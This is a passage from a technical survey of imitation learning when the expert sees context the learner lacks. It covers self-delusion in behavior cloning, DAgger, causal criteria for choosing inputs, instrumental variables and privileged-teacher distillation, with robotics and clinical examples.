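The change is positive, so the false belief keeps getting stronger. In general, the sign depends on two ratios. One compares how often the expert pulls the best arm with how often the expert pulls any particular other arm, here $0.6/0.1 = 6$. The other compares correct with incorrect feedback, here $0.75/0.25 = 3$. A false belief grows if the first ratio is larger and shrinks if the second is larger. With five arms, this gives the following thresholds:

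| Expert pulls the best arm | Feedback accuracy above which a false belief shrinks |
|---|---|
| 40% of the time | 73% |
| 60% | 86% |
| 90% | 97% |
| Always | no accuracy below 100% is enough |

A better expert is therefore harder to clone in this setting. Swamy and colleagues found the same pattern, in that the off-policy learner could tolerate a wider range of feedback noise when the expert made more mistakes.

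Vuorio and colleagues' two bandit learners calculated beliefs exactly, one with the expert's action probabilities and one without, so the result shows what the two formulas imply but not which one a trained network would learn. To test this, they trained a recurrent network, which carries a memory from step to step. They generated new expert episodes of 100 rounds throughout training, so the network could not run short of data. Over ten runs, it closely tracked the conditional policy, both on the expert's histories and on its own. More data of this kind only brings the network closer to that policy, which uses the wrong calculation.

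### What early mistakes cost in the long run

Swamy and colleagues call a problem *asymptotically realizable* if some policy available to the learner approaches the expert's behavior as its history grows. The bandit qualifies when the feedback is informative, because enough pulls reveal the best arm. They measure success by the expert's average reward per step minus the learner's, in the limit of very long episodes. A fixed number of early mistakes doesn't affect this measure if the learner recovers.

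Their Theorem 5.4 bounds this gap in three ways, assuming that long histories reveal everything about the context that the comparison with the expert needs:

- For a learner that can query the expert, the gap is at most $H\epsilon$. Here $\epsilon$ is the mismatch that remains late in the episode, measured on the learner's own histories, and $H$ is the most that one wrong action can cost if the expert takes over afterwards.
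- For a learner that matches the expert's rewards by acting in the environment, the gap is at most the late mismatch.
- For an off-policy learner, the gap is at most the sum of the mismatches at every step, including the first.

If the mismatches start at 0.4 and halve each time, the late mismatch and the first two bounds are all zero. The off-policy bound is 0.8 however long the episode lasts, because a clone may never recover from an early error.

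Theorem 5.5 states that this can happen. In the proof, a learner walks along a cliff, steps off at step $t$ with probability $1/(t+1)$, and earns nothing after a fall. Its error rate goes to zero, but its chance of still being on the cliff after $T$ steps is $\frac12 \cdot \frac23 \cdots \frac{T}{T+1} = \frac{1}{T+1}$. Its average reward therefore goes to zero, while the expert earns 1 at every step. The printed proof sums the losses as if the learner could fall more than once, which gives an infinite gap, but the corrected calculation still supports the point about accumulated errors.

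The cliff example is weaker evidence for on-policy methods than it may seem, because it contains no hidden context. Nobody can recover from a fall, so $H$ grows with the length of the episode and the first bound doesn't guarantee much either. The bandit is better evidence for on-policy learning, because a wrong pull there has no lasting effect.

### History on simulated and real robots

Swamy and colleagues also tested two simulated running robots whose target speed changed between episodes. The expert saw the target, but in the HalfCheetah task the learner saw only whether it was running above or below it, and in the Ant task the target stayed hidden for the first 200 steps. Some learners received only the current state, and others received the last five states and the four actions between them. Over four runs, adding this history made cloning worse on both robots but did not sharply hurt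 DAgger, whose predictions of the expert's actions eventually improved.

These tests do not separate self-delusion from ordinary drift. The clones had 25 demonstrations, while DAgger began with the same 25 and added nine rounds of 20 or 25 expert-labeled episodes. When Vuorio and colleagues repeated the HalfCheetah test with unlimited expert data, the clone with memory matched DAgger. They suggest that the earlier clone may have had too little data. The speed indicator was always accurate in that version, so the transitions revealed the target well enough. When they replaced the indicator with a random value 20% of the time, the clone relied on its own past actions instead and fell well short.

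Real robots can fail in a similar way when they have too little data. In *BPP*, Sobol Mark, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained a two-armed robot on tasks that require memory, such as searching drawers for a key. They compared a policy that saw only the current camera images, one that also received a regular sample of past images, and one that received only key moments chosen by a vision-language model. The table gives the success rates.

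| Task | Current images | With past images | With key moments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drawer search | 11.1% | 0% | 33.3% |
| Two handfuls of marshmallows | 40% | 25% | 65% |
| Mug replacement | 0% | 5% | 60% |
| Stacking puzzle | 6.5% | 21% | 56% |

With past images, the robot sometimes made the motion of dropping marshmallows when its gripper was empty, as if replaying a demonstration. But the human operators had no hidden information in these tasks, since the past images showed what the robot needed to know. Sobol Mark and colleagues attribute the error to poor coverage, because a robot that fumbles produces histories unlike any in the demonstrations. On the mug task, the policy with past images matched the key-moment policy once it had enough demonstrations.

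An engineer whose robot repeats itself can therefore test for the cause by adding demonstrations. This will stop the repetition if the cause is poor coverage, but not if it is self-delusion, because the extra demonstrations contain the same misleading link between action and context. Accuracy on expert demonstrations is an unreliable test, because it can improve while the robot gets worse at the task. When Sobol Mark and colleagues trained a network to report how many buttons it had already pressed in a simulated password task, its accuracy on unseen expert histories improved, but its success rate fell from 55.5% to 19.0%. *Workspace Models* (2026) still lists copying past actions among the main risks of giving robots long histories.

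### Asking the expert

DAgger removes the self-delusion because its training histories contain the learner's own actions. In the bandit, arm 3 is the best arm in 8% of the training episodes where the learner pulled it at random and failed. The expert therefore gives "arm 3" as the label in 14% of those episodes, the same probability that the interventional policy assigns to it. Ortega and colleagues call this *counterfactual teaching*: the learner takes its own action, but its loss depends on the probability it gave to the expert's action.

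The expert must see the context of the learner's episode, as a carer could by standing beside the robot. Records cannot replace this carer, because if the learner starts on the right and the record starts on the left, the record does not show what would have happened next. Ortega and colleagues point out that switching to a record that starts on the right does not help, because it may come from a patient of the other kind.

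Queries can help even when nothing is hidden. In *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?*, Viano, Moulin and colleagues (2026) studied learners whose networks are too small to represent the expert's policy. They proved that a learner with queries can succeed if it can represent the expert's value function, the expected reward after each action, which may be much simpler than the policy. Any offline method that relies on that condition alone needs an amount of data that grows with the number of states or the complexity of the expert's policies. In arrangement B, though, the obstacle at the start of an episode is missing information, which a larger network would not supply.

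### Comparing outcomes in the environment

Inverse reinforcement learning needs no expert during training, but the learner must act in the environment. On the 50/50 ward, sleeves catch in 10% of the carer's starts and 35% of a guessing robot's. A method that compares these rates can infer that catches are undesirable, and the robot can reduce them by changing sides after a catch. The comparison reveals the clone's mistake because it uses the robot's own episodes.

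In practice the training can be unstable. Vuorio and colleagues tested GAIL, a popular method that uses a discriminator to reward behavior that resembles the expert's. Even with four times as many episodes per update as the other methods, GAIL beat the clone in only one of three control tasks and did worse in the other two. It also failed in the bandit, where the expert chooses at random, because a single fixed choice can always maximize the reward that GAIL constructs.

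### Learning the context from exploration

Vuorio and colleagues propose a method that needs the records and practice in the environment, but neither an expert to query nor a reward. It trains three networks. An *encoder* $q$ turns a history into a belief about a hidden variable $z$, which stands in for the context. A *dynamics model* $p$ predicts the next state from the state, the action and $z$. A policy chooses actions from the state and $z$. Training repeats these steps:

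1. **Explore.** Run the current policy in the environment. It does not see the true context, so its actions carry no extra information about it.
2. **Fit the encoder and the dynamics model.** Maximize

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\log p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t,a_t,z)\big] - \beta\, D_{KL}\big(q(z \mid h_t)\,\|\,q(z \mid h_{t-1})\big).$$

The first term rewards a $z$ that helps predict the next state. The second, weighted by $\beta$, discourages changes in belief that do not improve the prediction.

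3. **Label the records.** Apply the encoder to each expert trajectory to infer its $z$.
4. **Clone.** Fit the policy to the expert's actions, given the state and the inferred $z$.

This procedure is called *variational inference* because it uses a trained approximation of the belief instead of calculating it exactly. The encoder learns $p_{\text{int}}$ instead of $p_{\text{cond}}$ because it trains on episodes in which actions are not evidence of the context. While working, the robot alternates between updating $z$ and acting on it.

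On the 50/50 ward, exploration would show that some patients' sleeves catch mostly on the left and other patients' mostly on the right. The encoder could then group the carer's records by where the sleeves caught, and the clone would learn which side the carer used for each group. The robot does not need to be told that the groups differ in their arms, so the labeling problem of arrangement A does not arise.

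Their Theorem 1 shows that the records alone can be enough under strong assumptions. There must be infinitely many demonstrations, each infinitely long, and every state-action pair must recur infinitely often in each one, a condition called *recurrence*. The learner can then estimate the transitions $\hat p_i$ and the expert's policy $\hat\pi_i$ separately for each demonstration $i$. In a new episode, it weights each demonstration by how well its transitions explain what has happened so far:

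$$\hat\pi_{\text{int}}(a_t \mid h_t) = \sum_i w_i\, \hat\pi_i(a_t \mid s_t), \qquad w_i \propto \prod_{j<t} \hat p_i(s_{j+1} \mid s_j,a_j).$$

The weights don't depend on the estimated expert policy, so the result equals the interventional policy. In the bandit, after a pull of arm 3 fails, demonstrations in which arm 3 usually succeeds get a third of the weight of the others, and the probability of pulling arm 3 falls to 8%.

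Recurrence excludes the experts for whom self-delusion is worst. An expert who always makes the same choice in a given state and context never tries the alternatives, so the records cannot show what happens when those are chosen. The carer's file, for example, shows a 10% rate of catches on both sides. It never shows the 60% rate on the unsuitable side, and without that rate the robot cannot learn that a catch suggests the side is unsuitable. Exploration provides the missing data.

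Vuorio and colleagues tested the method on the bandit and on three control tasks, with 5 or 6 runs each. The first control task was LunarLander, where the left and right engine controls were sometimes swapped and the simulator replaced 15% of actions with random ones. The second was HalfCheetah with the noisy indicator, and the third was an Ant task in which the robot had to reach a hidden goal. The method matched the interventional policy in the bandit and beat the plain clone in all three control tasks. It matched DAgger in LunarLander and HalfCheetah and came close in the Ant task, where the robot may set off in the wrong direction and DAgger's expert can show it how to recover.

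For these control tasks, they labeled each step with the belief at that moment instead of the one at the end of the episode, a change the theory does not cover. They also did not try to limit the amount of practice, so the results do not show whether a physical robot could practice that much. *Online Adaptation to Latent Physical Properties for Learning from Demonstration* (2026) applies a related idea to handling objects. Its policy updates an estimate of physical properties from errors in predicting how the object moves, so if it detects an off-center weight during one lift, it can adjust the next grasp.

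The remedies differ mainly in what the engineer must provide.

| Remedy | Expert to query | Practice in the environment | Main condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAgger | yes | yes | The expert sees the context of the learner's episodes |
| Inverse reinforcement learning | no | yes | Training on a changing reward succeeds |
| Variational inference | no | yes, to explore | Transitions reveal the context, in the records as well |
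| Identification from records alone | no | no | Very long records in which the expert tries everything |

### Partial fixes

Retraining a model on its own episodes can correct its predictions without improving its skill. Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*, trained a small transformer on games in which experts opened a padlock with 15 switches. Ten switches had the same correct setting in every game, and the other five had a secret setting that only the experts knew. Because the lock always opened for the experts, the model learned to predict that it would also open after its own guesses. After further training on its own games, labeled with their true outcomes, the model's prediction error fell from 1.39 to 0.18, on a scale where 0 is perfect, but the share of games it solved rose only from 16.3% to 17.1%.

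Filtering noise from the records is not enough either. Shao and colleagues handle records that combine an expert's private information with the disturbances of arrangement C. Let $k$ be the number of steps after which disturbances are independent. Their method looks for a policy $\pi_h$ whose errors average zero given the history up to $k$ steps earlier:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[a_t - \pi_h(h_t) \mid h_{t-k}\big] = 0.$$

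In their simulations, this method beat plain cloning, while cloning with history did no better than cloning without it. But the method aims to learn the conditional policy, which is the expert's average action given the recorded history. It removes the disturbance from the expert's actions but still treats the learner's own actions as evidence.

Their bound also depends on how much the history reveals about the context. Without disturbances, the expert's total reward exceeds the learner's by at most $T^2(2\epsilon/\sqrt{m} + 2\delta)$ over $T$ steps, where $\epsilon$ is the training error, $m$ is the number of dimensions of an action, and $\delta$ bounds how much the history leaves unknown about the context. More training data can reduce $\epsilon$ but not $\delta$.

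### When no history is enough

History cannot help if nothing in it depends on the context. In the original two-patient example, the transitions are the same for both kinds of patient, so the robot learns no more about which kind it has from six starts than from one. On the 70/30 ward, the conditional policy repeats its first side and the interventional policy draws a new side each time, but both are right 58% of the time. Always choosing the carer's more common side is right more often on that ward but usually wrong on the 30% ward. The robot cannot tell from its observations which ward it is on.

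An imperfect measurement of the context can provide some of the missing information about it. *Causal Imitation Learning Under Measurement Error and Distribution Shift* (2026) studies the case where records include noisy measurements of a hidden variable the expert responds to, and conditions may differ between training and use.

History also doesn't help if the learner makes an irreversible mistake before it reveals the context. *A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap* (Vuorio, Fellows and colleagues, 2024) describes an agent facing two doors. Behind one is gold, with a reward of 10, and behind the other is a tiger, with a penalty of 100. The expert knows where the tiger is and opens the right door at once. An imitator opens a door at random and, ignoring discounting, scores −45 on average. It could have listened at the doors first, for a penalty of 1, learned where the tiger was and scored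 9.

The expert never listens, so listening does not appear in the demonstrations and would not appear even in perfect labels from that expert. The proposed solution infers the goal from the demonstrations and adds the engineer's estimate of the penalty for exploring. It then uses a simulator to plan for an agent that does not know the context. For the dressing robot, the equivalent might be gently testing each arm before the first attempt, which the carer never needed to do.

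## Choosing which recorded variables the policy may use

Records that omit what the expert saw often include readings that the expert never used. A robot's log may include a compass heading or a vibration signal, and a hospital's may include a dozen vital signs. Some of these readings help predict the expert's actions without having influenced them. A policy that relies on such a reading can do worse than one that ignores it, even when trained on unlimited records.

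### A compass that misleads

Tagor and colleagues give an example small enough to work out by hand. A robot at a junction can take an exposed route, which succeeds only in calm weather, or a sheltered one, which succeeds 75% of the time in any weather. The wind blows in a quarter of the recorded episodes, so the exposed route also succeeds 75% of the time. The expert cannot sense the wind, so it has no reason to prefer either route. It takes whichever one it is facing, which is the sheltered route two times in three.

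The records include a compass reading but not the direction the expert faced. In calm weather the compass points to the route the expert faced, and in wind it points to the other route.

| Compass points to | Calm, share of episodes | Windy, share of episodes | Expert takes the route shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed route | 1/4 | 1/6 | 60% |
| Sheltered route | 1/2 | 1/12 | 86% |

A clone that picks the more likely action for each reading will follow the compass. This is a mistake because the clone then takes the exposed route when wind is most likely. The wind blows in 40% of the episodes where the compass points to that route and in only 14% of the others. The next table shows how much this worsens the clone's results, both in the recorded weather and in a place where the wind blows 75% of the time.

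| Policy | Value, wind 25% | Value, wind 75% |
|---|---|---|
| Expert | 0.75 | 0.58 |
| Clone without compass, copying the expert's proportions | 0.75 | 0.58 |
| Clone without compass, always taking the likelier route | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Clone with compass, copying the expert's proportions | 0.72 | 0.52 |
| Clone with compass, always taking the likelier route | 0.69 | 0.40 |

The compass contains useful information. A learner with access to the reward would take the exposed route when the compass points to the sheltered one, and would earn 0.81 in the recorded weather. A learner that imitates the expert would make the opposite choice, because the expert's choices depended on the direction it faced and not on the wind.

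Tagor and colleagues also prove that reweighting the recorded situations cannot fix this. Several robust versions of cloning give some situations more weight, but the most common action for each compass reading stays the same, so they all return the policy that follows the compass.

### Causal diagrams and the pi-backdoor criterion

A *causal diagram* has a point for each variable and an arrow from each cause to its direct effects. In the example, one arrow runs from the action to the reward. The other connection between them is

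$$\text{action} \leftarrow \text{direction faced} \rightarrow \text{compass} \leftarrow \text{wind} \rightarrow \text{reward}.$$

A connection like this, with arrows pointing either way, is a *path*. Whether it creates a statistical link between its ends depends on which variables the policy uses as inputs:

- A variable with an arrow leaving it along the path passes the link on, unless it is an input. Using it as an input blocks the path.
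- A variable where two arrows meet, called a *collider*, blocks the path unless it or one of its effects is an input.

The compass is a collider. Wind and direction are unrelated, but if the compass points to the exposed route and the expert faced the sheltered one, the wind must have been blowing. Using the compass as an input therefore opens a path between wind and direction that was closed.

Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim (2022), in *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders*, turn these rules into a test for a single decision. Take a set $Z$ of variables that the policy can see before it acts, and delete the arrows that leave the action. The set meets the *$\pi$-backdoor criterion* if it blocks every remaining path between the action and the reward. In that case, cloning with only $Z$ as input, $\pi(a \mid z) = P(a \mid z)$, gives the same distribution of rewards as the expert's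 policy:

$$\sum_{z,a} P(z)\,\pi(a \mid z)\,P(y \mid do(a), z) = \sum_{z,a} P(z)\,P(a \mid z)\,P(y \mid a, z) = P(y).$$

The criterion justifies replacing $P(y \mid do(a), z)$, the distribution of $y$ when the action is set from outside, with $P(y \mid a,z)$, its distribution when the expert chose the action. The learner does not need to know either distribution, because the records do not have to include the reward.

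Conversely, if no set meets the criterion, no policy computed from the records matches the expert in every environment with that diagram. No set meets it in arrangement B of the two-patient example, because the weak arm affects both the carer's choice and the reward, and the robot sees nothing that blocks this path. Zhang and colleagues give a driving example in which a drone films traffic but misses the tail light of the car in front. A human driver who responds to the light gets a reward of 1, and a clone gets 0.5.

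Sometimes a policy can use the causes of a missing variable in its place. *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Kumor, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2022) describes a driver who reacts to car horns that a self-driving car cannot detect. If the car has cameras on every side, it can see the traffic that caused the honking and match the driver. Without the side cameras, its value drops from 1 to 0.5.

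Zhang and colleagues tested the criterion on a simulated version of the highway data. The records included the braking of a car on the left, which depended on the hidden tail light and on weather that also affected the reward. A learner that used only the speed of the car in front nearly reproduced the expert's reward distribution, with a distance of 0.0018 between them. When the learner also used the braking of the car on the left, the distance was 0.2937.

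The theorem assumes that the policy's inputs appear in the records, so it does not cover arrangement A, where the robot sees the arm but the file omits it. It also compares the learner with the expert in the same environment, so it gives no general guarantee under a context shift.

### When the diagram alone is not enough

If no set meets the criterion, the recorded data may still help. Zhang and colleagues look for a *surrogate*, a recorded result that carries all of the action's influence on the reward. They then choose a policy that makes each value of the surrogate as frequent as it was for the expert.

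Suppose the surrogate is whether dressing finishes within five minutes, and this happened in 60% of the expert's episodes. If always starting on the left would achieve it 80% of the time and always starting on the right 40%, the robot should start on the left with probability

$$\frac{0.6 - 0.4}{0.8 - 0.4} = 0.5.$$

(The formula printed in the paper assigns this probability to the other action.) The engineer must be able to work out the 80% and the 40% from the records, which requires further assumptions about the diagram.

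This method does not work in the two-patient example. The carer always chooses the suitable side and so succeeds more often than any policy that ignores the arm, which leaves the equation with no solution between 0 and 1. The method works when the expert did no better than some mixture of fixed actions, so the expert's private information was not essential.

### How causal confusion differs

In 2019, Pim de Haan, Dinesh Jayaraman and Sergey Levine described a related problem called *causal confusion*. Kumor and colleagues explain that in this problem the expert and the learner see the same variables, but the learner does not have the causal diagram. The earlier example of the car that keeps braking because it braked a moment ago is a case of causal confusion, since the records include the yellow light.

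In that situation, the learner can learn the expert's own policy. Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2026) prove in *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* that cloning matches the expert if no hidden variable confounds the records and the inputs include every recorded variable that directly influences the expert's action. The learner only has to identify those variables, and de Haan and colleagues proposed targeted interventions to do so. In the junction example, identifying the expert's true input would not help because the records don't include the direction the expert faced, so the best available choice is to leave the compass out of the policy's inputs.

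### Several decisions in a row

When there is more than one decision, checking each action separately against the original diagram can give the wrong answer. Kumor and colleagues show this with two hidden coin tosses. The expert sees the first coin and repeats it as the first action. A recorded signal then shows whether the coins differ, and the expert repeats the signal as the second action. The reward is 1 if the two actions together reveal the second coin, as the expert's always do. An imitator that cannot see the first coin has to guess it, and no later action can raise its average reward above 0.5.

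This case satisfies the standard criterion for sequences of actions, which was developed for estimating the effects of treatments. The criterion checks the first action as if someone had fixed the second one from outside. But an imitator's second action responds to the signal, which depends on the same hidden coin as the expert's first action.

The *sequential $\pi$-backdoor criterion* corrects this by checking the actions in reverse order. Before each check, the diagram is redrawn so that every later action depends only on the imitator's inputs. The action passes if its inputs block every non-causal path to the reward in the new diagram, or if it no longer affects the reward, which can happen when later actions make up for any mistake. Kumor and colleagues prove that imitation is possible for every environment with a given diagram exactly when each action passes.

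### Mazes with wind and tremors

Tagor and colleagues applied the criterion to simulated robots in mazes. In one pair of tasks, a four-legged robot walks through gusts of wind. The expert sees which way the robot's body faces, while the imitator has a compass that the wind deflects. In the other pair, a humanoid walks through tremors, and the imitator has a disturbed vibration sensor instead of the robot's velocity. The causal methods leave out the compass and the vibration sensor, while the ordinary methods use every reading.

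Applying the exact criterion to a 2,000-step episode took 4.1 hours, and the list of inputs kept growing with each step. Tagor and colleagues therefore solve the problem for a short episode and apply the resulting pattern of inputs within a sliding window of $k$ steps. They prove that this is correct if the causal structure is the same at every step and no connection through hidden causes, or through the parents of variables connected in this way, reaches back more than $k$ steps.

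The second assumption is stricter than it sounds. Tagor and colleagues construct a case in which each arrow and each hidden cause spans only one step, yet a one-step window fails because the links join into a longer path. They conclude that two steps would be enough, but hidden causes in their example link each step to the next throughout the episode, so a similar path bypasses any window shorter than the episode. A context that lasts a whole episode causes the same problem because it connects every step to every other. The guarantee therefore suits short-lived contexts, such as brief gusts, better than lasting ones, such as a patient's impairment.

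Choosing the right inputs does not prevent drift, which is why the causal clone fell further behind the expert on longer tasks. Tagor and colleagues therefore adapted two methods in which the learner also practices in the environment. *Causal SQIL* gives a reward of 1 to each recorded expert step and 0 to each of the learner's own, then applies reinforcement learning. *Causal IQ-Learn* fits a long-run value function that implies a reward under which the expert's behavior is good. The causal versions differ from the originals only in their inputs. The table gives success rates in percent.

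| Task | Expert | Causal cloning | Causal SQIL | Causal IQ-Learn | Cloning | SQIL | IQ-Learn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, medium maze | 87.6 | 77.9 | 90.7 | 84.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ant, large maze | 55.9 | 39.8 | 45.0 | 58.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Humanoid, medium maze | 33.8 | 10.4 | 24.7 | 19.1 | 5.4 | 0.1 | 2.4 |
| Humanoid, large maze | 7.0 | 8.0 | 8.0 | 3.0 | 5.0 | 0 | 0 |

Tagor and colleagues report that their methods reach 90% of the expert's success rate on average. This is correct if the rates are summed over the four tasks, but the easy mazes contribute most of that total. In the medium humanoid maze, Causal SQIL reached 73% of the expert's rate and Causal IQ-Learn 57%. Results from the large humanoid maze provide little evidence about any method, because the expert itself usually failed and most differences are within the margin of error.

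During training, while the wind followed the same pattern as in the records, the ordinary methods earned about as much reward as the causal ones, and sometimes more. They failed when the pattern changed, and they failed more often when the wind disturbed the compass more strongly. In the medium ant maze, at 15% of full strength, ordinary SQIL succeeded 80.2% of the time and Causal SQIL 86.5%. At 50% strength, the rates were 0% and 87.8%. Leaving out the compass can also hurt performance when the disturbance is weak. At 15% strength, an occupancy-matching learner did slightly better with the compass (80.5%) than without it (76.6%).

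The theorem's guarantee does not cover these tests. The direction the robot faces affects both how it moves and what the expert does, so hiding it violates the exact criterion, as Tagor and colleagues acknowledge. The causal methods still worked because the remaining readings, such as joint angles and velocities, were enough to control the robot.

To use this approach, an engineer must know the diagram beforehand. Records can contradict some diagrams, for example by showing a link between two variables that the diagram treats as unrelated. But the engineer cannot use them to check arrows into a reward that nobody recorded. If an engineer at the junction wrongly believed that the wind had no effect on success, their diagram would allow the compass as an input. The records would be the same as if the belief were true, so the engineer would discover the mistake only when the robot started to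 fail.

### Noisy measurements as proxies

Other methods use a noisy measurement instead of discarding it. *Causal Imitation Learning Under Measurement Error and Distribution Shift* presents CausIL, a method for cases where experts respond to a hidden variable whose recorded measurement contains error. CausIL treats this measurement and the previous state as two proxies for the hidden variable.

Suppose a clinician steps up treatment whenever a patient's lactate, a blood value that reflects how severe an illness is, is high. Lactate is high 30% of the time overall. The records contain only an unreliable lactate reading, which is high for 90% of high values and 20% of low ones, so 41% of all readings are high. Among records of patients with a fast pulse, the engineer finds the following.

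| Pulse an hour earlier | High readings | Clinician steps up treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 48% | 40% |
| Fast | 76% | 80% |

Between the two rows, high readings rise by 28 points and treatment by 40, or 1.43 points of treatment for each point of readings. Extending this line down to the overall rate of 41% gives $40 - 1.43 \times 7 = 30\%$. This is how often the clinician would step up treatment if patients with a fast pulse had high lactate only as often as everyone else. The general formula does the same with matrices:

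$$P(A^{(s)}) = P_{A \mid Z,s}\; P_{W \mid Z,s}^{-1}\; P_W.$$

Here $A^{(s)}$ is the action the expert would take if someone set the current state to $s$, $Z$ is the previous state, and $W$ is the measurement. CausIL then chooses the most probable action, which in the example is not to step up treatment.

That may be the wrong choice for these patients. If the two rows contain equal numbers of records, 60% of patients with a fast pulse have high lactate. A clone that always steps up treatment for them matches the clinician's decision 60% of the time, and CausIL only 40%. The paper proves that, when conditions stay the same, the cloning rule minimizes the error measure used in its tests. CausIL gains its advantage when the link between pulse and lactate changes. In a hospital where only 30% of patients with a fast pulse have high lactate, CausIL matches the clinician 70% of the time and the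 clone 30%. A new measuring device would not affect CausIL's rule either, because after training the rule depends only on the current state. But the rule still depends on how common high lactate was overall, so CausIL does not solve context shift.

The intensive-care test used real vital signs from a public dataset that does not record treatments, so a formula generated the clinician's decisions. The formula used five vital signs and the previous lactate value to set one of three levels of support. The learner saw the lactate value only with added noise. CausIL made fewer errors than two clones when the test patients had higher lactate and longer stays, and also when the measurement noise changed. The clone that used the noisy measurement did much worse after the noise changed. The test shows that the method can work with realistic patient histories, but not that real clinicians' decisions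 satisfy the method's assumptions.

Those assumptions are demanding. The previous state may influence the expert only through the current state and the hidden variable. The measurement error must not depend on either state. The proxies also need at least as many distinct values as the hidden variable and must vary enough with it. An engineer can check from the records whether the matrix in the formula has an inverse, but only if they already know how many values the hidden variable has. The other conditions involve the hidden variable, so the engineer cannot confirm them from the records. If those conditions are false, the formula still returns an answer, and the engineer could detect the problem only if that answer were impossible, such as a negative probability.

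### Removing noise the expert did not see

In arrangement C, a disturbance unknown to the expert changes both the state and the recorded action. The standard remedy is an instrument, such as the staff rota in the earlier example of combining logs from two wards. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (Shao, 2025) gives the example of fuel costs, which affect airline ticket sales only by changing ticket prices.

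For imitation, an old enough state can serve as the instrument. Suppose a pilot always steers a drone back by half its distance from the planned course. A gust adds $u$ to the distance and also turns the drone by $u$, which the log records as steering. If $z$ is the distance before the gust, the current distance and the recorded action are

$$s = z + u, \qquad a = -0.5\,s + u.$$

Let $z$ and $u$ be independent, with variances 3 and 1. A clone that fits a straight line to the log finds a slope of $-0.5 + 1/4 = -0.25$, so it corrects only a quarter of the distance. Using only the variation that comes from $z$ gives

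$$\frac{\text{Cov}(a,z)}{\text{Cov}(s,z)} = \frac{-1.5}{3} = -0.5,$$

which is the pilot's actual rule. The instrument must date from before the disturbance. If the gust had already added $u$ to $z$ and then pushed the drone by another $u$, the same calculation would give a slope of $-0.3$.

The engineer therefore needs to know how long disturbances last. Shao and colleagues assume this is known. Zeng, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *Confounded Causal Imitation Learning with Instrumental Variables*, estimate it from the records with a method called C2L, which tries older and older states as instruments. For each candidate, it fits a policy whose errors average zero at every value of the candidate, then tests whether the errors are independent of the candidate. A valid instrument passes this test, while an invalid one can leave errors that average zero but vary more at some values than at others,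 which the test detects.

The test cannot detect invalid instruments if all relationships are linear and all noise is normal. In that case, errors that are uncorrelated with the candidate are also independent of it, so every candidate passes, including the one that gave $-0.3$ for the drone. Zeng and colleagues prove that the test works in linear models if some of the noise is not normal. For nonlinear models, they assume that an invalid instrument always leaves a detectable dependence.

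They tested C2L on LunarLander and two simulated walking robots, with disturbances lasting three to seven steps. Given enough trajectories, it picked the right instrument more than 80% of the time in every setting, and about 90% of the time on the walking robots. The resulting policies beat plain cloning and two earlier methods that assume shorter disturbances. The policies also beat cloning when there was no disturbance to remove. The theory does not explain this, so part of the advantage may come from other differences between the programs.

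Both instrument methods assume that the disturbance adds to the expert's intended action, so they don't model a disturbance that makes the pilot's controls more or less sensitive. Neither method has a valid instrument if the disturbance lasts the whole episode, because no recorded state comes before it.

The engineer also has to decide which hidden variables are noise. Shao and colleagues remove the noise and use the history to infer what the expert knew, whereas C2L treats every hidden variable as noise. Applied to the carer's choices, that assumption would average away the difference between patients with a weak left arm and the others, which the robot needs to learn. The engineer cannot tell from the file whether the variation is noise, because 70 left starts and 30 right ones could come from a carer who responds to the patient's arm or from a faulty logger. Someone who knows how the carer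 worked has to say which it was.

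## Deciding what a teacher may see

In robotics and language modeling, the expert is often a privileged teacher, a trained model that sees information unavailable to the *student* trained to copy it. Engineers call this training *distillation*. They decide what the teacher sees, so the missing context is a design choice. More information usually makes the teacher better at the task, but it can also make the teacher worse to copy.

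### The imitation gap

In *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination*, Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2020) use the term *imitation gap* for the difference between a teacher's policy and the policy a student learns by copying it. Like any clone in arrangement B, the student can at best reproduce the teacher's average policy over the states the student cannot tell apart. This average can be much worse than the best policy available to the student.

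Suppose the dressing robot on the 50/50 ward can find the weak arm by pressing gently on each one, which reduces its reward by 0.1. A teacher that can see which arm is weak never presses, so the student learns to choose an arm at random and earns 0.5 on average, although pressing first would earn 0.9.

Weihs and colleagues give an example in which the student searches, but badly. An agent starts in the middle of a corridor with the goal at one end. The teacher sees the goal and walks straight to it. If each end is 10 steps away and the student sees only one cell ahead, its best policy is to walk toward one end and turn back if the goal isn't there, which takes 19 steps on average. A student that copies the teacher instead steps left or right at random until it sees an end, and averages 91 steps. Perfect memory would not help, because the student gets no information about the goal's location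 until it sees an end.

Copying first and learning from reward afterward can also backfire. In another of their examples, one door gives a reward of 1 to anyone who enters a fixed code. Of three unlocked doors, one gives 2 and the others give −2, and only the teacher knows which one gives 2. By copying the teacher, the student learns to open an unlocked door at random, for an average reward of −0.67. To do better, it must learn to stop opening unlocked doors and then find the code by chance.

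### When copying is good enough

The student can do almost as well as the teacher if it can nearly always work out the state from what it has seen. Song, Rohatgi and colleagues (2025) bound the difference in *To Distill or Decide?*. Let $\varepsilon_h$ be the probability that the student's best guess of the state at step $h$ is wrong. If the total reward lies between 0 and 1, a student that averages the teacher's choices over its correct beliefs about the state loses at most $2\sum_h \varepsilon_h$ compared with the teacher. With ten steps and a 1% chance of a wrong guess at each, the loss is at most 0.2.

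Cai, Liu and colleagues (2024) prove in *Provable Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning with Privileged Information* that if the student's history always determines the state, distillation finds a nearly optimal policy using data and computation that grow only polynomially with the size of the problem. Without this condition, distillation can fail even when the observations are informative enough for other methods to succeed.

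Song and colleagues compared distillation with reinforcement learning on three simulated walking tasks, in which the students normally received the last three observations. Distillation became less competitive as they added random noise to the motors, because the current state was then harder to infer from recent observations. They also found that a teacher trained with extra motor noise could be better to copy than one trained for the exact conditions of the task. Such a teacher tends to act similarly in similar states, so a student that slightly misjudges the state still chooses nearly the right action.

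### Restricting the teacher with RAIL

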